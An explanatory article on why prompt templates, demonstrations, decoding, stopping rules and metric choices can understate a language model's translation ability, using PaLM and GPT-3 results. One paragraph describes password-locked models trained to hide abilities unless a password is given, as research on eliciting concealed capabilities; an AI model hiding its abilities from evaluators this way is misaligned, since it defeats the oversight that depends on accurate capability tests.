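# How prompting choices can understate a language model's translation ability

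## How a language model is asked to translate, and how the result is scored

Machine translation is the use of a computer program to translate text from one human language into another. For decades, engineers built programs only for this task and trained them on parallel text, which consists of sentences paired with their translations. A large language model is a neural network that developers train to continue text of all kinds, and it can also translate. To measure how well it translates, an evaluator gives it hundreds or thousands of sentences and compares its output with human translations. The score depends not only on the model but also on how the evaluator phrased the request and processed the output before scoring it. When those choices suit the model badly, the score understates the model's ability. The elicitation gap is the difference between the score that one procedure gives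 and the best score that any procedure in a stated set can give.

### From next-token prediction to translation

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the text so far. The software around it picks one, appends it, and runs the model again on the lengthened text. This general-purpose loop can produce a translation if the text so far consists of "French:", a French sentence, a line break and "English:". Where that pattern occurs on web pages, the same sentence in English usually follows, so the model gives a high probability to English words with the right meaning.

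A model can learn to do this with little deliberate teaching. *Prompting PaLM for Translation* (Vilar, Freitag and colleagues, 2022) examined PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. Its training text was 78% English and 3.3% French, and Google did not deliberately include parallel text. Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), cited by Vilar and colleagues, attributed PaLM's translation ability to bilingual passages that had been included by accident, and found the pattern of language name, colon and text among them.

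PaLM in this form is a base model, trained only to continue text. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further to carry out requests. A base model given the prompt "translate into English: Le chat dort" may plausibly continue with a second French sentence, since the line could well come from a school worksheet. An instruction-tuned model normally returns the translation, perhaps after a polite phrase. The survey *Bridging the Linguistic Divide* (2025), by Gain, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, reports that models without instruction tuning often keep producing text after the translation is complete, in patterns too varied for a simple rule to cut off. Further training mostly prevents this.

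### One French sentence, step by step

Take the sentence "Le chat dort sur le canapé depuis ce matin." A human translator has supplied the reference, the translation against which the evaluator will compare the output: "The cat has been sleeping on the sofa since this morning." The evaluator now has to write a prompt, which is all the text that the model receives before it produces its output. With the layout that Vilar and colleagues used, it might look like this:

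```
French: Il pleut depuis trois jours.
English: It has been raining for three days.
French: Le chat dort sur le canapé depuis ce matin.
English:
```

The template is the fixed part of the prompt, here the language names, the colons and the line breaks. It is the first thing the evaluator chooses. The evaluator could instead use the labels "fr" and "en", or put a full sentence of instruction at the top.

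The rain sentence with its translation is a demonstration. The evaluator decides how many demonstrations to include and where to get them. Researchers call each demonstration a "shot", so the prompt above is one-shot. A zero-shot prompt has no demonstrations, a few-shot prompt has one to about twenty, and a many-shot prompt has hundreds or more. Vilar and colleagues used five demonstrations for most of their results, and they compared choosing them at random with choosing ones that resembled the sentence to be translated.

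Prompts also differ in how much text they ask the model to translate at once. Vilar and colleagues gave PaLM each test sentence without the sentences around it, because the systems they compared it with worked that way. They list this as one possible reason their results underestimate the model.

Decoding is the procedure for picking tokens from the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, and raising a setting called temperature makes less probable tokens more likely to be drawn. A temperature of zero is equivalent to greedy decoding. In the PaLM experiments, temperatures above zero tended to make the translations worse, so the team used greedy decoding.

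After "morning," a base model is likely to continue the pattern with "French:" and a new sentence on the next line, so the evaluator sets a stopping rule. For PaLM, the rule was to halt at the first line break, which works as long as the model writes one sentence per line.

The next step is to clean up the output, though Vilar and colleagues skipped it and used the text before the line break verbatim. With an instruction-tuned model, an evaluator may have to remove quotation marks or an opening such as "Here is the translation", because extra words that match nothing in the reference lower the BLEU score.

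Suppose the cleaned output is "The cat has been asleep on the couch since this morning." This translation is correct and differs from the reference in two words. Its score depends on the measure and even on the measure's settings. For English to French, Vilar and colleagues computed a BLEU score of 42.3, while Chowdhery and colleagues, who introduced PaLM, had reported 44.0 in a comparable test. Vilar and colleagues traced the difference to the tokenizer, the routine that splits text into words before the counting starts. With the other tokenizer, their unchanged output also scored 44.0.

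### The test sets

One sentence is too little to judge a model's translation ability, so evaluators use standard collections of sentences. The best known come from WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, which has long published news texts with reference translations for its competition. The 2014 French–English set has 3,003 sentences, and the 2021 sets that Vilar and colleagues used for German and Chinese have between 1,000 and 1,948.

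Older test sets are a problem especially for language models, because their sentences have been on the web for years and may have ended up in the training data. When Vilar and colleagues removed reference translations that shared a run of 15 tokens with PaLM's training text, 69.2% of the 2014 French-to-English set remained, compared with at least 97.9% of each 2021 set. A set's name can also leave it unclear which sentences an evaluator used. Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, points out that the 2014 English–German set exists in two versions, with 2,737 and 3,004 sentences.

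WMT covers only some languages each year. For the rest, researchers mostly use FLORES, Meta's collection of sentences from English Wikimedia pages, professionally translated into about 200 languages. Because every language has the same sentences, an evaluator can test almost any pair, including pairs with no other test set.

### BLEU and chrF++

BLEU is the oldest measure still in wide use. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *BLEU*, based it on n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. For each *n* from 1 to 4, one counts how many n-grams of the output also occur in the reference and divides by the number of n-grams in the output. This is the precision *pₙ*. A word earns credit only as often as it occurs in the reference: an output made of "the" seven times, set against "The cat is on the mat", gets 2/7 and not 7/7. The score is the geometric mean of the four precisions, multiplied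 by a brevity penalty BP:

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP}\cdot\exp\left(\frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4}\ln p_n\right),\qquad \text{BP}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c>r\\ e^{\,1-r/c} & \text{if } c\le r\end{cases}$$

Here *c* is the length of the output and *r* is the length of the reference. The penalty is needed because a very short output can reach high precision with a few safe words.

In the example of the cat on the couch, the output and the reference each have 12 tokens, counting the full stop, so the brevity penalty is 1. The precisions are 10/12, 7/11, 4/10 and 2/9, and BLEU is 0.47. An output that leaves out part of the meaning, "The cat has been sleeping on the sofa.", has precisions of 9/9, 7/8, 6/7 and 5/6. It has 9 tokens against the reference's 12, so its brevity penalty is 0.72 and its BLEU is 0.64. The incomplete translation scores higher because it happens to use the reference's words.

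Papineni and colleagues knew that scores for single sentences could go wrong like this. They intended BLEU for whole test sets, where it adds up the counts over all sentences before dividing, and they expected such errors to even out between systems. This is more likely when the systems translate in a similar style.

BLEU runs from 0 to 1, though most papers multiply it by 100. The score is not a percentage of correct translation. In the original experiments, a human translator scored 0.35 against four references per sentence and 0.26 against two. Post found that different ways of preparing the reference changed the score of the same output by up to 1.8 points on the 100-point scale, more than many published improvements. He wrote a program, SacreBLEU, that standardizes the preparation and prints the settings next to the score.

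A gentler way of counting overlap is chrF, which works on characters. "Asleep" and "sleeping" are simply different words for BLEU, but they share the letters "sleep", and chrF gives credit for that. This helps most in languages where words take many endings. Popović (2017), in *CHRF++*, added single words and word pairs to runs of up to six characters. With *P* as the average share of the output's n-grams that occur in the reference, and *R* as the average share of the reference's n-grams that occur in the output, the score is

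$$\text{chrF++} = (1+\beta^2)\,\frac{P\cdot R}{\beta^2 P+R},\qquad \beta=2,$$

where the value of β gives *R* twice the weight of *P*. The result lies between 0 and 100, and higher is better.

### COMET, BLEURT and MQM

Neither formula measures meaning. Translating a word as "couch" when the reference has "sofa" lowers the BLEU score as much as translating it as "roof". To address this, researchers train neural networks, called learned metrics, to predict the rating a human would give.

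To build *BLEURT*, Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020) started with BERT, a language model that turns text into numerical representations, and trained it first on about 6.5 million artificially altered Wikipedia sentences and then on human ratings. BLEURT compares the output only with the reference, while COMET also uses the source sentence. In *COMET*, Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020) tested COMET on pairs of translations that humans had ranked. For English to German, their best version put the better translation first in about 71% of pairs, compared with about 62% for BLEU (converted from the rank correlations they report). Both figures are too low to justify much trust in the score of a single sentence. Over whole test sets, COMET's advantage has been steady enough to change which metric researchers use, and *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation*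 (2026), a thesis, switches from BLEU to COMET as its main measure partway through.

Higher scores are better on both BLEURT and COMET, but the range isn't always fixed. BLEURT's last step is a linear function, so its scores have no built-in minimum or maximum. Only one variant of the early COMET models limited scores to between 0 and 1. Scores from the widely used 2022 COMET model nearly always fall in that range. Papers tend to multiply both measures by 100, which makes them look like BLEU scores.

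Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) is a method for human experts to score translations. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) sets out a version in which professional translators read each segment in the context of its document and mark up to five errors. A major error adds 5 points, a minor error 1, and a minor punctuation error 0.1, while a segment too garbled to analyse gets 25. Each segment therefore scores between 0 and 25, and the system's score is the average, with lower being better. The translation with the cat on the couch would get 0. The one without "since this morning" would probably get 5 for a major omission, so MQM would rank the two in the opposite order from BLEU.

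MQM is expensive, but it can change how translations rank. Freitag and colleagues used it to rescore ten English-to-German translations from WMT 2020, three of them by humans. WMT's own raters had ranked one of the human translations last. Under MQM, where lower scores are better, the human translations took the top three places, with averages from 0.75 to 1.41. The best machine translation averaged 2.02.

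In other versions of MQM, higher scores are better. According to *Contextual Metric Meta-Evaluation by Measuring Local Metric Accuracy* (2025), the WMT 2022 data contain two such sets of scores, one from Google that runs from −25 to 0 and one from the company Unbabel that runs from minus infinity to 100.

### Why scores on different measures cannot be compared

*Navigating the Metrics Maze* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) explains that COMET points can't be converted to BLEU points at a fixed rate, because the measures differ in how often they are right as well as in their ranges. The team took 6,530 pairs of translation systems that humans had compared, and checked how large a lead on each measure had to be before it matched the human ranking in a given share of cases.

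| Measure | Usual range | Better | Lead at which 80% of rankings match the human ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0 to 100 | higher | 2.34 |
| chrF (without the word n-grams) | 0 to 100 | higher | 1.63 |
| BLEURT (BLEURT-20 model) | no fixed limits | higher | 1.07 |
| COMET (2022 model, times 100) | about 0 to 100 | higher | 0.56 |
| MQM (as in Freitag and colleagues) | 0 to 25 | lower | not applicable, since it is a human judgement |

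A COMET lead of 0.94 agrees with human judges 90% of the time, but no BLEU lead reaches that level. The thresholds are also averages, and for BLEU they hide a large difference between kinds of comparison. A lead of 2 BLEU points agreed with human judges about 90% of the time when one system was an improved version of the other, but about 55% of the time when the systems were unrelated, which is barely better than chance. Comparing a language model with a dedicated translation system is plainly the second case. Comparing two prompts for one model is presumably closer to the first, though Kocmi and colleagues did not test that.

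The PaLM results contain an example of the second case. From English to German, Google Translate scored 39.8 BLEU and PaLM, with its better demonstrations, scored 32.8, but the professional translators gave them nearly equal MQM scores of 1.59 and 1.58 (lower is better). From Chinese to English, the BLEU gap was almost the same, 32.2 to 25.3, but the translators rated Google Translate better, 3.12 to 3.60. Vilar and colleagues observed that PaLM translates less literally than conventional systems, which would reduce its n-gram matches whether or not the meaning is right.

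## What a model's real translation ability can mean

PaLM scored 32.8 BLEU translating English to German with one particular choice of demonstrations, decoding method and stopping rule. To claim that a score like this understates the model's ability, an evaluator needs another score to compare it with, and people disagree about which one to use.

### Defining the elicitation gap

Let *M* be a model with fixed weights. Let *e* be an elicitation procedure, meaning everything the evaluator does to get translations from the model: the template, demonstrations, decoding, and clean-up. For a fixed test set and metric, the score depends only on *M* and *e*, so we can write it as *S(M, e)*.

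Now let *E* be the set of procedures that the evaluator permits. The model's ability relative to *E* is the highest expected score on new sentences that any procedure in *E* gives:

$$A_E(M)=\max_{e\in E}\ \mathbb{E}\big[S(M,e)\big]$$

The expectation on the right runs over fresh test sets made of the same kind of text. Without it, a procedure could come out on top because it happened to suit the particular sentences in one test set. If *e₀* is the procedure that the evaluator actually used, the elicitation gap is

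$$G_E(M,e_0)=A_E(M)-S(M,e_0).$$

Some results on GPT-3, the model that OpenAI introduced in 2020, show how much depends on *E*. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, ran seven prompts for French-to-English translation on a version of GPT-3 called Curie. Three followed OpenAI's own format, with zero, one or ten demonstrations. The others were the plain layout with "French:" and "English:", again with zero, one or ten demonstrations, and a sentence announcing a masterful translator. Take OpenAI's format without demonstrations, which scored 18.7 BLEU in their rerun, as *e₀*. The gap is then anything from 0 to 14.7 points:

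| Permitted procedures (*E*) | Best BLEU score | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's format, no demonstrations | 18.7 | 0 |
| OpenAI's format, up to ten demonstrations | 27.9 | 9.2 |
| All three templates, no demonstrations | 33.3 | 14.6 |
| All seven prompts | 33.4 | 14.7 |

These scores come from one test set, so they only estimate the expected values in the definition. OpenAI had also reported 38.3 with 64 demonstrations, a prompt that Reynolds and McDonell couldn't rerun because of limits on OpenAI's interface. If *E* includes that prompt, the gap is nearly 20 points, though this assumes that both teams used the same model, which is uncertain.

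So "the elicitation gap of Curie is 14.7" is incomplete without specifying *E*. Adding procedures to *E* can only raise the ability or leave it unchanged, and there is no natural place to stop. The expected gap is zero by definition if *E* contains only *e₀*. If *E* contains every possible prompt, some of those prompts include the right answer, so almost any model that can copy text counts as a perfect translator.

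The evaluator also has to decide what counts as part of the model and what counts as part of the test procedure. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, count only the network's core function as the model, and treat even the tokenizer and the decoding as conditions of the test. They admit that this is largely a convention, and suggest as a rule of thumb that whatever stays fixed in every evaluation may as well count as part of the model. For example, the provider of a commercial chatbot may insert hidden instructions before the user's text. An outside evaluator can't vary those instructions, so for that evaluator the model is the network plus the instructions.

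### Competence and performance

Linguists faced a version of this problem long before language models existed. Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, which is what a speaker knows of a language, from performance, which is what the speaker says and understands on a given occasion. The psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of a native English speaker who knows how to conjugate "swim" but slips and says "I swimmed yesterday". The same speaker may get lost in a sentence with several nested clauses because working memory is limited. Firestone calls such obstacles performance constraints. An English speaker who doesn't understand Mandarin, by contrast, lacks the knowledge itself.

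Psychologists who study infants have to tell these two situations apart without being able to ask. Babies may drop their toys because they don't understand gravity or because they can't control their hands well. So researchers showed them puppet shows in which an object either rested on a surface or floated in mid-air. The infants stared longer at the floating object, apparently because it surprised them. The test needs no motor control, and Firestone interprets the result as evidence that infants know more about gravity than their handling of toys suggests.

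A stopping rule that cuts off a two-line translation after its first line is a performance constraint in this sense. If the model has hardly any Wolof vocabulary, its failure to translate into Wolof is a lack of competence. This distinction doesn't give us a number for competence, since *A_E(M)* is itself a performance, the best one available within *E*. Competence is a hypothesis about what inside the model would explain why some procedures work and others don't. That hypothesis is also less secure for a machine than for a person. Inframethodology's *Performance and Competence* repeats roboticist Rodney Brooks's warning that when a person does one demanding thing well, we can assume they can do many related things, but we can't assume that of a machine. A person who translates French well can presumably also say what a French paragraph is about, but we would have to test whether a model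 can.

### Four candidates for "real ability"

**The score under a typical user's prompt** is what a company wants to know before it gives a translation tool to its staff. It is the average of *S(M, e)* over the prompts that users write, which can be far below the maximum. If nine of ten equally common prompts give 5 BLEU and the tenth gives 35, the average is 8. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) similarly counts a capability as present if the average result, over a range of inputs and prompts, stays significantly above a baseline and survives small changes of wording. It calls capabilities "latent" if they need the right prompt or an intervention in the model's internal workings to appear.

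This score is a questionable measure of the model's ability because it depends on the users. If they all learned to write the tenth prompt, the score would rise from 8 to 35 with no change in the model. Harding and Sharadin distinguish what a model can do from what people can do with it.

A model's real translation ability can mean its **best score over *E***. Harding and Sharadin think that most machine learning researchers have something like this in mind. On this view, a model can do a task if it does the task reliably under at least some conditions. This meaning suits comparisons between models, because different models need different prompts. Reynolds and McDonell also tested a smaller version of GPT-3, Babbage. Curie led Babbage by 2.8 BLEU with OpenAI's zero-shot prompt, by 9.8 with the plain zero-shot layout, and by 6.9 when each model had its own best prompt. Only the last comparison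 gives each model its best chance, and it can still be unfair if someone searched harder for a good prompt for one model than for the other.

The best score an evaluator has found may also be lower than the best score in *E*. This matters a great deal to people who test models for dangerous abilities. In Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, the goal of a capability evaluation is to produce an upper bound on the scores that particular models will achieve. The highest score among the prompts tried is a lower bound on *A_E(M)*, and deriving an upper bound from it requires further assumptions about the search.

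**The score after light fine-tuning.** Instead of searching for better prompts, an evaluator could briefly train the model on a few hundred translations. This assumes that so little training can't teach a language, so any ability the model shows afterwards must have been there already. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* tested this idea on models known to have hidden abilities. The models had been trained to show those abilities only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality examples of the task was often enough to bring the abilities back without the password. According to the paper, the method may be unreliable where no such examples exist, and good translations are scarce for many small languages.

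Fine-tuning produces a second model, so a score measured after fine-tuning strictly belongs to that model. Harding and Sharadin accept the score as indirect evidence about the original model if the fine-tuning took very few resources compared with the original training. The limit matters because, with enough training data, even a network that starts with no French will learn to translate it. Where to set the limit is the same sort of decision as the choice of *E*.

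**What the model would do if it tried.** Harding and Sharadin propose this meaning, which they adapt from a long philosophical debate about human abilities. On their account, a model can do a task if, under some conditions, its output reliably succeeds whenever that output is best explained as directed at the task. They describe such output as "trying" without claiming that the model has intentions.

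Harding and Sharadin offer a test for whether a model is trying to do a task. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked what 23 + 34 is. If it is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when the question becomes "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" For translation, the test separates two kinds of failure that BLEU doesn't distinguish. A base model that follows "Le chat dort" with another French sentence hasn't tried to translate. A model that writes "The cat is sleeping on the roof" when the source has "canapé" (sofa) has tried and made a mistake. Harding and Sharadin would exclude the first output before judging the model's translation ability, but would count the second.

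The test is awkward for translation, as its proponents concede, because almost any change to a sentence changes its correct translation. An evaluator can change only the template, but the model may then use "couch" instead of "sofa", so the test would have to accept different words with the same meaning.

Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse all translation requests so thoroughly that no prompt gets around it. The statement "if it tried, it would succeed" might still be true, yet most people would say the model has lost the ability. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge this problem and mention a possible fix, which is to require that the model have some real probability of producing the translations.

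### Three hard cases

If the evaluator pastes the reference translation into the prompt, the model copies it and scores 100 BLEU. The best score over *E* is useless as a measure of ability if *E* permits such prompts. The typical user's prompt avoids this problem because someone who has the translation doesn't need to ask for it. Fine-tuning has a similar problem if the training data includes the test sentences.

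Harding and Sharadin's account explains what has gone wrong. They imagine a user who tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is correct, but the model isn't adding, since it would also output 57 for 24 + 34. An evaluator can test for copying in the same way, by changing "chat" to "chien" in the French sentence and leaving the pasted reference unchanged. If the model still outputs "cat", it was copying. The simplest remedy is to restrict *E* to procedures that may depend on the source sentence but never on its reference. That doesn't help when the model has memorized the reference during training, because the answer is then in *M*, where restrictions on prompts can't remove it.

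Prompts that include a dictionary are harder to classify. If a prompt gives an entry for every word of the sentence, such as "canapé: sofa", the model still has to choose between senses, put the words in order and pick the tense. Its output will follow changes in the source, so it counts as an attempt at translation, but the prompt supplied some of the knowledge the model needed. For such cases, *Beyond Elicitation* (2025) distinguishes prompts that bring out knowledge the model has from prompts that supply knowledge it lacks.

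*E* can fall on either side of that line. Human translators use dictionaries, so it is reasonable to test a model with one, but not to report the result as the model's unaided ability. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a paper on diagnosing failures of models that handle images as well as text, measures the probability of success under three conditions: with nothing supplied, with the task's prerequisites supplied correctly, and with false ones supplied. This scheme carries over well to translation, where the difference between the first two results would be the dictionary's contribution. The third result is harder to interpret. If a dictionary wrongly translates "chat" as "horse" and the model writes "horse", the model may have lacked the right word, or it may have had the right word and followed the prompt instead. Hundreds of demonstrations raise the same problem as a dictionary, because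 they contain vocabulary too.

In the third case, the evaluator runs many prompts on every sentence, compares each output with the reference, and keeps the best one per sentence. Writing *s(e, x)* for the score of procedure *e* on sentence *x*, and using a metric that averages over sentences, we always have

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{e\in E} s(e,x)\Big]\ \ge\ \max_{e\in E}\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[s(e,x)\big].$$

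If one prompt scores 80 and 40 on two sentences and another scores 40 and 80, each averages 60, but picking the better output for each sentence gives an average of 80. Nobody could obtain that 80 in actual use, because knowing which output to pick requires the reference translation. The restriction on *E* excludes picking outputs this way, but it allows a program that picks between outputs without seeing the reference, since such a program is just another procedure.

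With enough tries, picking the best output for each sentence also makes lucky guesses look like ability. If each output has a 1% chance of being right, independently of the others, then 500 outputs contain at least one right answer more than 99% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) therefore counts a problem as within a model's capability only if the model's probability of solving it is above a set threshold. A high score from this method shows that good translations occur among the outputs, but not that the model produces them reliably.

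### Why a failure proves less than a success

The writer Gwern Branwen (2020), in *GPT 3*, an early and very long account of experiments with the model, argued that testing can prove that a model has some piece of knowledge but can't prove that it lacks it. What matters, on this view, is "whether any prompt works". Applied to translation, the argument goes like this:

1. A model can translate at a certain level if at least one permitted procedure reliably gets translations of that level from it.
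2. So a high score under one permitted procedure is enough to establish the ability.
3. A low score under one procedure leaves all the other procedures untried.
4. Procedures differ so much in their results that an untried one may well succeed.
5. So a low score doesn't establish that the ability is absent.

In the notation from earlier, *A_E(M)* is at least as large as the expected score of each procedure *e* in *E*. Any one procedure therefore gives a lower bound on the ability, but finding an upper bound requires accounting for every procedure in *E*.

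The first premise is a definition, and someone who cares about typical users will reject it. The second needs the qualification that the success wasn't copied, memorized or lucky. Branwen points out that it is hard to ace an IQ test by accident and trivial to fail one on purpose. That is fair for long tests, but it doesn't apply to a handful of impressive outputs. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, tested a prompt meant to make GPT-3 answer sensible questions and reply "Yo be real" to nonsense ones, and he reported every example he ran. GPT-3 sometimes replied "Yo be real" to meaningful questions, and it answered "I don't know" to many easy ones.

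Branwen has a good deal of evidence for the fourth premise. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 scored below chance in OpenAI's own paper but above 70% with better prompting. Davis and the psychologist Gary Marcus collected questions that GPT-3 got wrong when they used it through a text adventure game built on top of it. When another researcher gave GPT-3 the failed questions directly, it solved half of them. Much newer models can also be this sensitive to prompting. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) measured how often models ask a clarifying question when a request is vague. A single encouraging prompt raised the rate for Qwen3.5-27B from 1.6% to 38.4%.

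A failure is still evidence that a model lacks ability. Suppose an able model fails under a sensible prompt 30% of the time, while an unable one always fails. Starting from even odds, one failure reduces the probability that the model is able to about 23%, and four independent failures reduce it to under 1%. But if the four prompts share a bad stopping rule, they will fail together, and the last three failures will add almost no evidence. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) makes a similar point about single test items, which a model can fail because of ambiguous wording, unstable output or a mistake in the program that reads the answer.

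### Whether anyone can show that a model cannot translate

One objection to Branwen's argument is that it makes "the model cannot" untestable. If a critic tries 50 prompts and gets gibberish, a defender can reply that the 51st might have worked. If that reply is always available, no result could count against the claim that a model can translate Wolof, and there is little point in testing it. A commenter on *Development and interpretation of evals is complicated* sees this as a fundamental limit of tests that look only at a model's outputs, which can support claims of inability only with heavy qualifications.

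I think the objection succeeds against the unqualified claim that no procedure whatever would work.

An evaluator can still make the narrower claim that no procedure in a stated set *E* brings the model up to a stated score. Under Harding and Sharadin's protocol, the evaluator concludes that the model lacks the ability if it doesn't succeed reliably under any of the conditions tested. Branwen also allows a negative verdict, once the tester has ruled out a bad prompt, too little context, noisy sampling and a tokenizer that hides the relevant letters or digits from the model. In one of Branwen's experiments, GPT-3 had to tell whether a string of digits had odd or even parity. The probabilities it gave to the two answers stayed at almost exactly 50:50 however many examples the prompt contained. This is stronger evidence of inability than a run of wrong answers, because the probabilities show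 no trace of the ability even before the software picks a token.

Firestone uses chimpanzees to illustrate a well-supported conclusion that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees that grow up around English speakers don't learn to speak, but they may just have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among humans and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar, and his vocal tract couldn't explain that failure. An evaluator can likewise remove obstacles that might hide a model's translation ability, such as a problem with the stopping rule or an unclear language label, and see whether the model still fails.

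How much a negative result covers depends on how the evaluator searched. If *E* is a list of 40 prompts, the evaluator can run them all and report that "none of these 40 prompts gets more than 15 chrF++ from this model into Wolof." That claim covers every prompt in *E*, and anyone with access to the model can check it. If a 41st prompt then scores 30, the claim is still true, but the evaluator's *E* was too small to support much of a conclusion about the model. If *E* is too large to run in full, a random sample supports a weaker conclusion. When 100 randomly drawn prompts all fail, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3% of the prompts in *E* would succeed. One of those few could still be excellent, so the sample is better evidence of what users will typically get than of the maximum.

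## The GPT-3 case: do examples teach translation or only signal the task?

GPT-3 translated French rather badly when OpenAI asked it a plain question, and much better when the prompt also contained 64 example translations. Many readers concluded that the model had learned from the examples. In 2021 Reynolds and McDonell argued that GPT-3 already knew how to translate French, and that the examples mostly showed it which task to do. Models have improved a lot since then, but GPT-3's low score is still the clearest case of a published translation result that depended on a poor prompt.

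### OpenAI's test with 0, 1 and 64 examples

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained eight models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters and called the largest GPT-3. By word count, 93% of the training text was English and 7% was in other languages. They used ordinary next-token prediction, with nothing designed for translation.

The team tested translation between English and French, German and Romanian, in both directions. For each test sentence, they drew the demonstrations at random from the training data that came with the task. Sixty-four pairs come to a page or two of text. For decoding they used beam search, which keeps several partial translations going at once (four, in this case) and favours the most probable. These are the BLEU scores of the largest model:

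| Demonstrations | En→Fr | Fr→En | En→De | De→En | En→Ro | Ro→En |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.2 | 21.2 | 24.6 | 27.2 | 14.1 | 19.9 |
| 1 | 28.3 | 33.7 | 26.2 | 30.4 | 20.6 | 38.6 |
| 64 | 32.6 | 39.2 | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.0 | 39.5 |

The average over the six directions rises from 22.0 with no examples to 29.6 with one and 33.8 with 64. The gain from the first example varies widely by direction, from 1.6 points for English to German up to 18.7 for Romanian to English.

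People understandably called this learning, since a conventional translation system also improves as it gets more sentence pairs, and the paper's title describes language models as "few-shot learners". Brown and colleagues also found that, across their tasks as a whole, demonstrations often helped larger models more. They suggested that larger models might be better at "meta-learning", their term for acquiring broad skills in training and then using them to adapt quickly to the task in the prompt.

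Despite the title "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", Brown and colleagues said in a footnote that their terms were neutral on whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognizes one from its training. In their list of limitations, they described a spectrum between the two. They thought the model might learn to unscramble words or use an invented word from scratch, but that translation "clearly must be learned during pretraining". So on translation, Reynolds and McDonell disagreed less with Brown and colleagues than with a common reading of their results.

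### Two templates in one comparison

According to an appendix to the paper, the prompt for the cat sentence without demonstrations would have been "Q: What is the English translation of Le chat dort sur le canapé depuis ce matin. A:". With one or more demonstrations, the team dropped the question and wrote each pair as a French sentence, an equals sign and the English sentence. So between the first and second rows of the table, they changed the template as well as adding an example, and we can't tell from the scores how much each change mattered. The template stays the same only in the step from 1 to 64 demonstrations.

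The same appendix to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* lists the results for all eight models. For French to English, with BLEU computed by SacreBLEU (which is why the figures for the largest model differ a little from those above), they are:

| Parameters | No demonstrations | 1 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.3 | 1.5 | 5.3 |
| 350 million | 3.0 | 16.3 | 26.2 |
| 760 million | 3.9 | 24.4 | 29.5 |
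| 1.3 billion | 3.6 | 27.0 | 32.2 |
| 2.7 billion | 21.2 | 30.0 | 35.1 |
| 6.7 billion | 15.5 | 31.6 | 36.4 |
| 13 billion | 22.4 | 31.4 | 38.3 |
| 175 billion | 21.9 | 35.6 | 41.4 |

The zero-shot column is an implausible measure of these models' ability in French. It would mean that the 6.7-billion-parameter model is worse at French than the 2.7-billion-parameter one, and that multiplying the size by 65, from 2.7 to 175 billion, adds less than one point. With 64 demonstrations, the 350-million-parameter model scores 26.2, which is more than GPT-3 scores without any, although GPT-3 is 500 times as large. The column probably largely reflects how often each model responded with a translation at all. The pattern isn't the same in every direction, however. From English to French, the largest model scored 31.3 without demonstrations and the next largest 15.3.

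Brown and colleagues warned that zero-shot tests can be "unfairly hard" because an instruction may leave the expected format unclear. But they mentioned translation as a case where a person would probably know what to do from the instruction alone.

### What Reynolds and McDonell tried

Reynolds and McDonell had a small budget and tested one direction, French to English, on the WMT 2014 set. They used Curie and the smaller Babbage through OpenAI's programming interface. Their "simple colon" prompt is the plain layout with the two language names:

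```
French: Le chat dort sur le canapé depuis ce matin.
English:
```

Demonstrations, where there are any, go above this in the same layout. The "master translator" prompt has no demonstrations and reads like a line from a story:

```
A French phrase is provided: Le chat dort sur le canapé depuis ce matin.
The masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase into English:
```

They also reran OpenAI's own prompts, with ten demonstrations in place of 64, since the models behind the interface might not behave exactly like the ones in the paper. This is their full table of BLEU scores:

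| Prompt | Demonstrations | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's format, as published | 0 | 15.5 | 22.4 |
| OpenAI's format, as published | 1 | 31.6 | 31.4 |
| OpenAI's format, as published | 64 | 36.4 | 38.3 |
| OpenAI's format, rerun | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's format, rerun | 1 | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| OpenAI's format, rerun | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Simple colon | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Simple colon | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
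| Simple colon | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Master translator | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

The published rows are Brown and colleagues' scores for the models with 6.7 and 13 billion parameters. Reynolds and McDonell inferred that these models were Babbage and Curie, whose sizes OpenAI hadn't disclosed.

On Curie, the colon prompt with no examples scores 33.3, while the rerun of OpenAI's format with ten examples scores 27.9. Comparing results within the colon format better isolates the effect of examples, because the template stays the same. Going from no examples to ten adds 0.1 points on Curie and 0.6 on Babbage.

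One example makes the colon prompt worse, by 5.7 points on Curie and 5.5 on Babbage. Reynolds and McDonell looked at the outputs and found that the content of the example was leaking into the translation. The sentence about three days of rain, followed by the one about the cat on the sofa, can read like consecutive lines of one story, and a model trained to continue text may bring the rain into the second line. Ten unrelated sentences are hard to read as a story, so the only pattern left is that each French line has its English version below it. This explanation fits the recovery at ten examples, but Reynolds and McDonell don't say how many of the outputs showed the leak.

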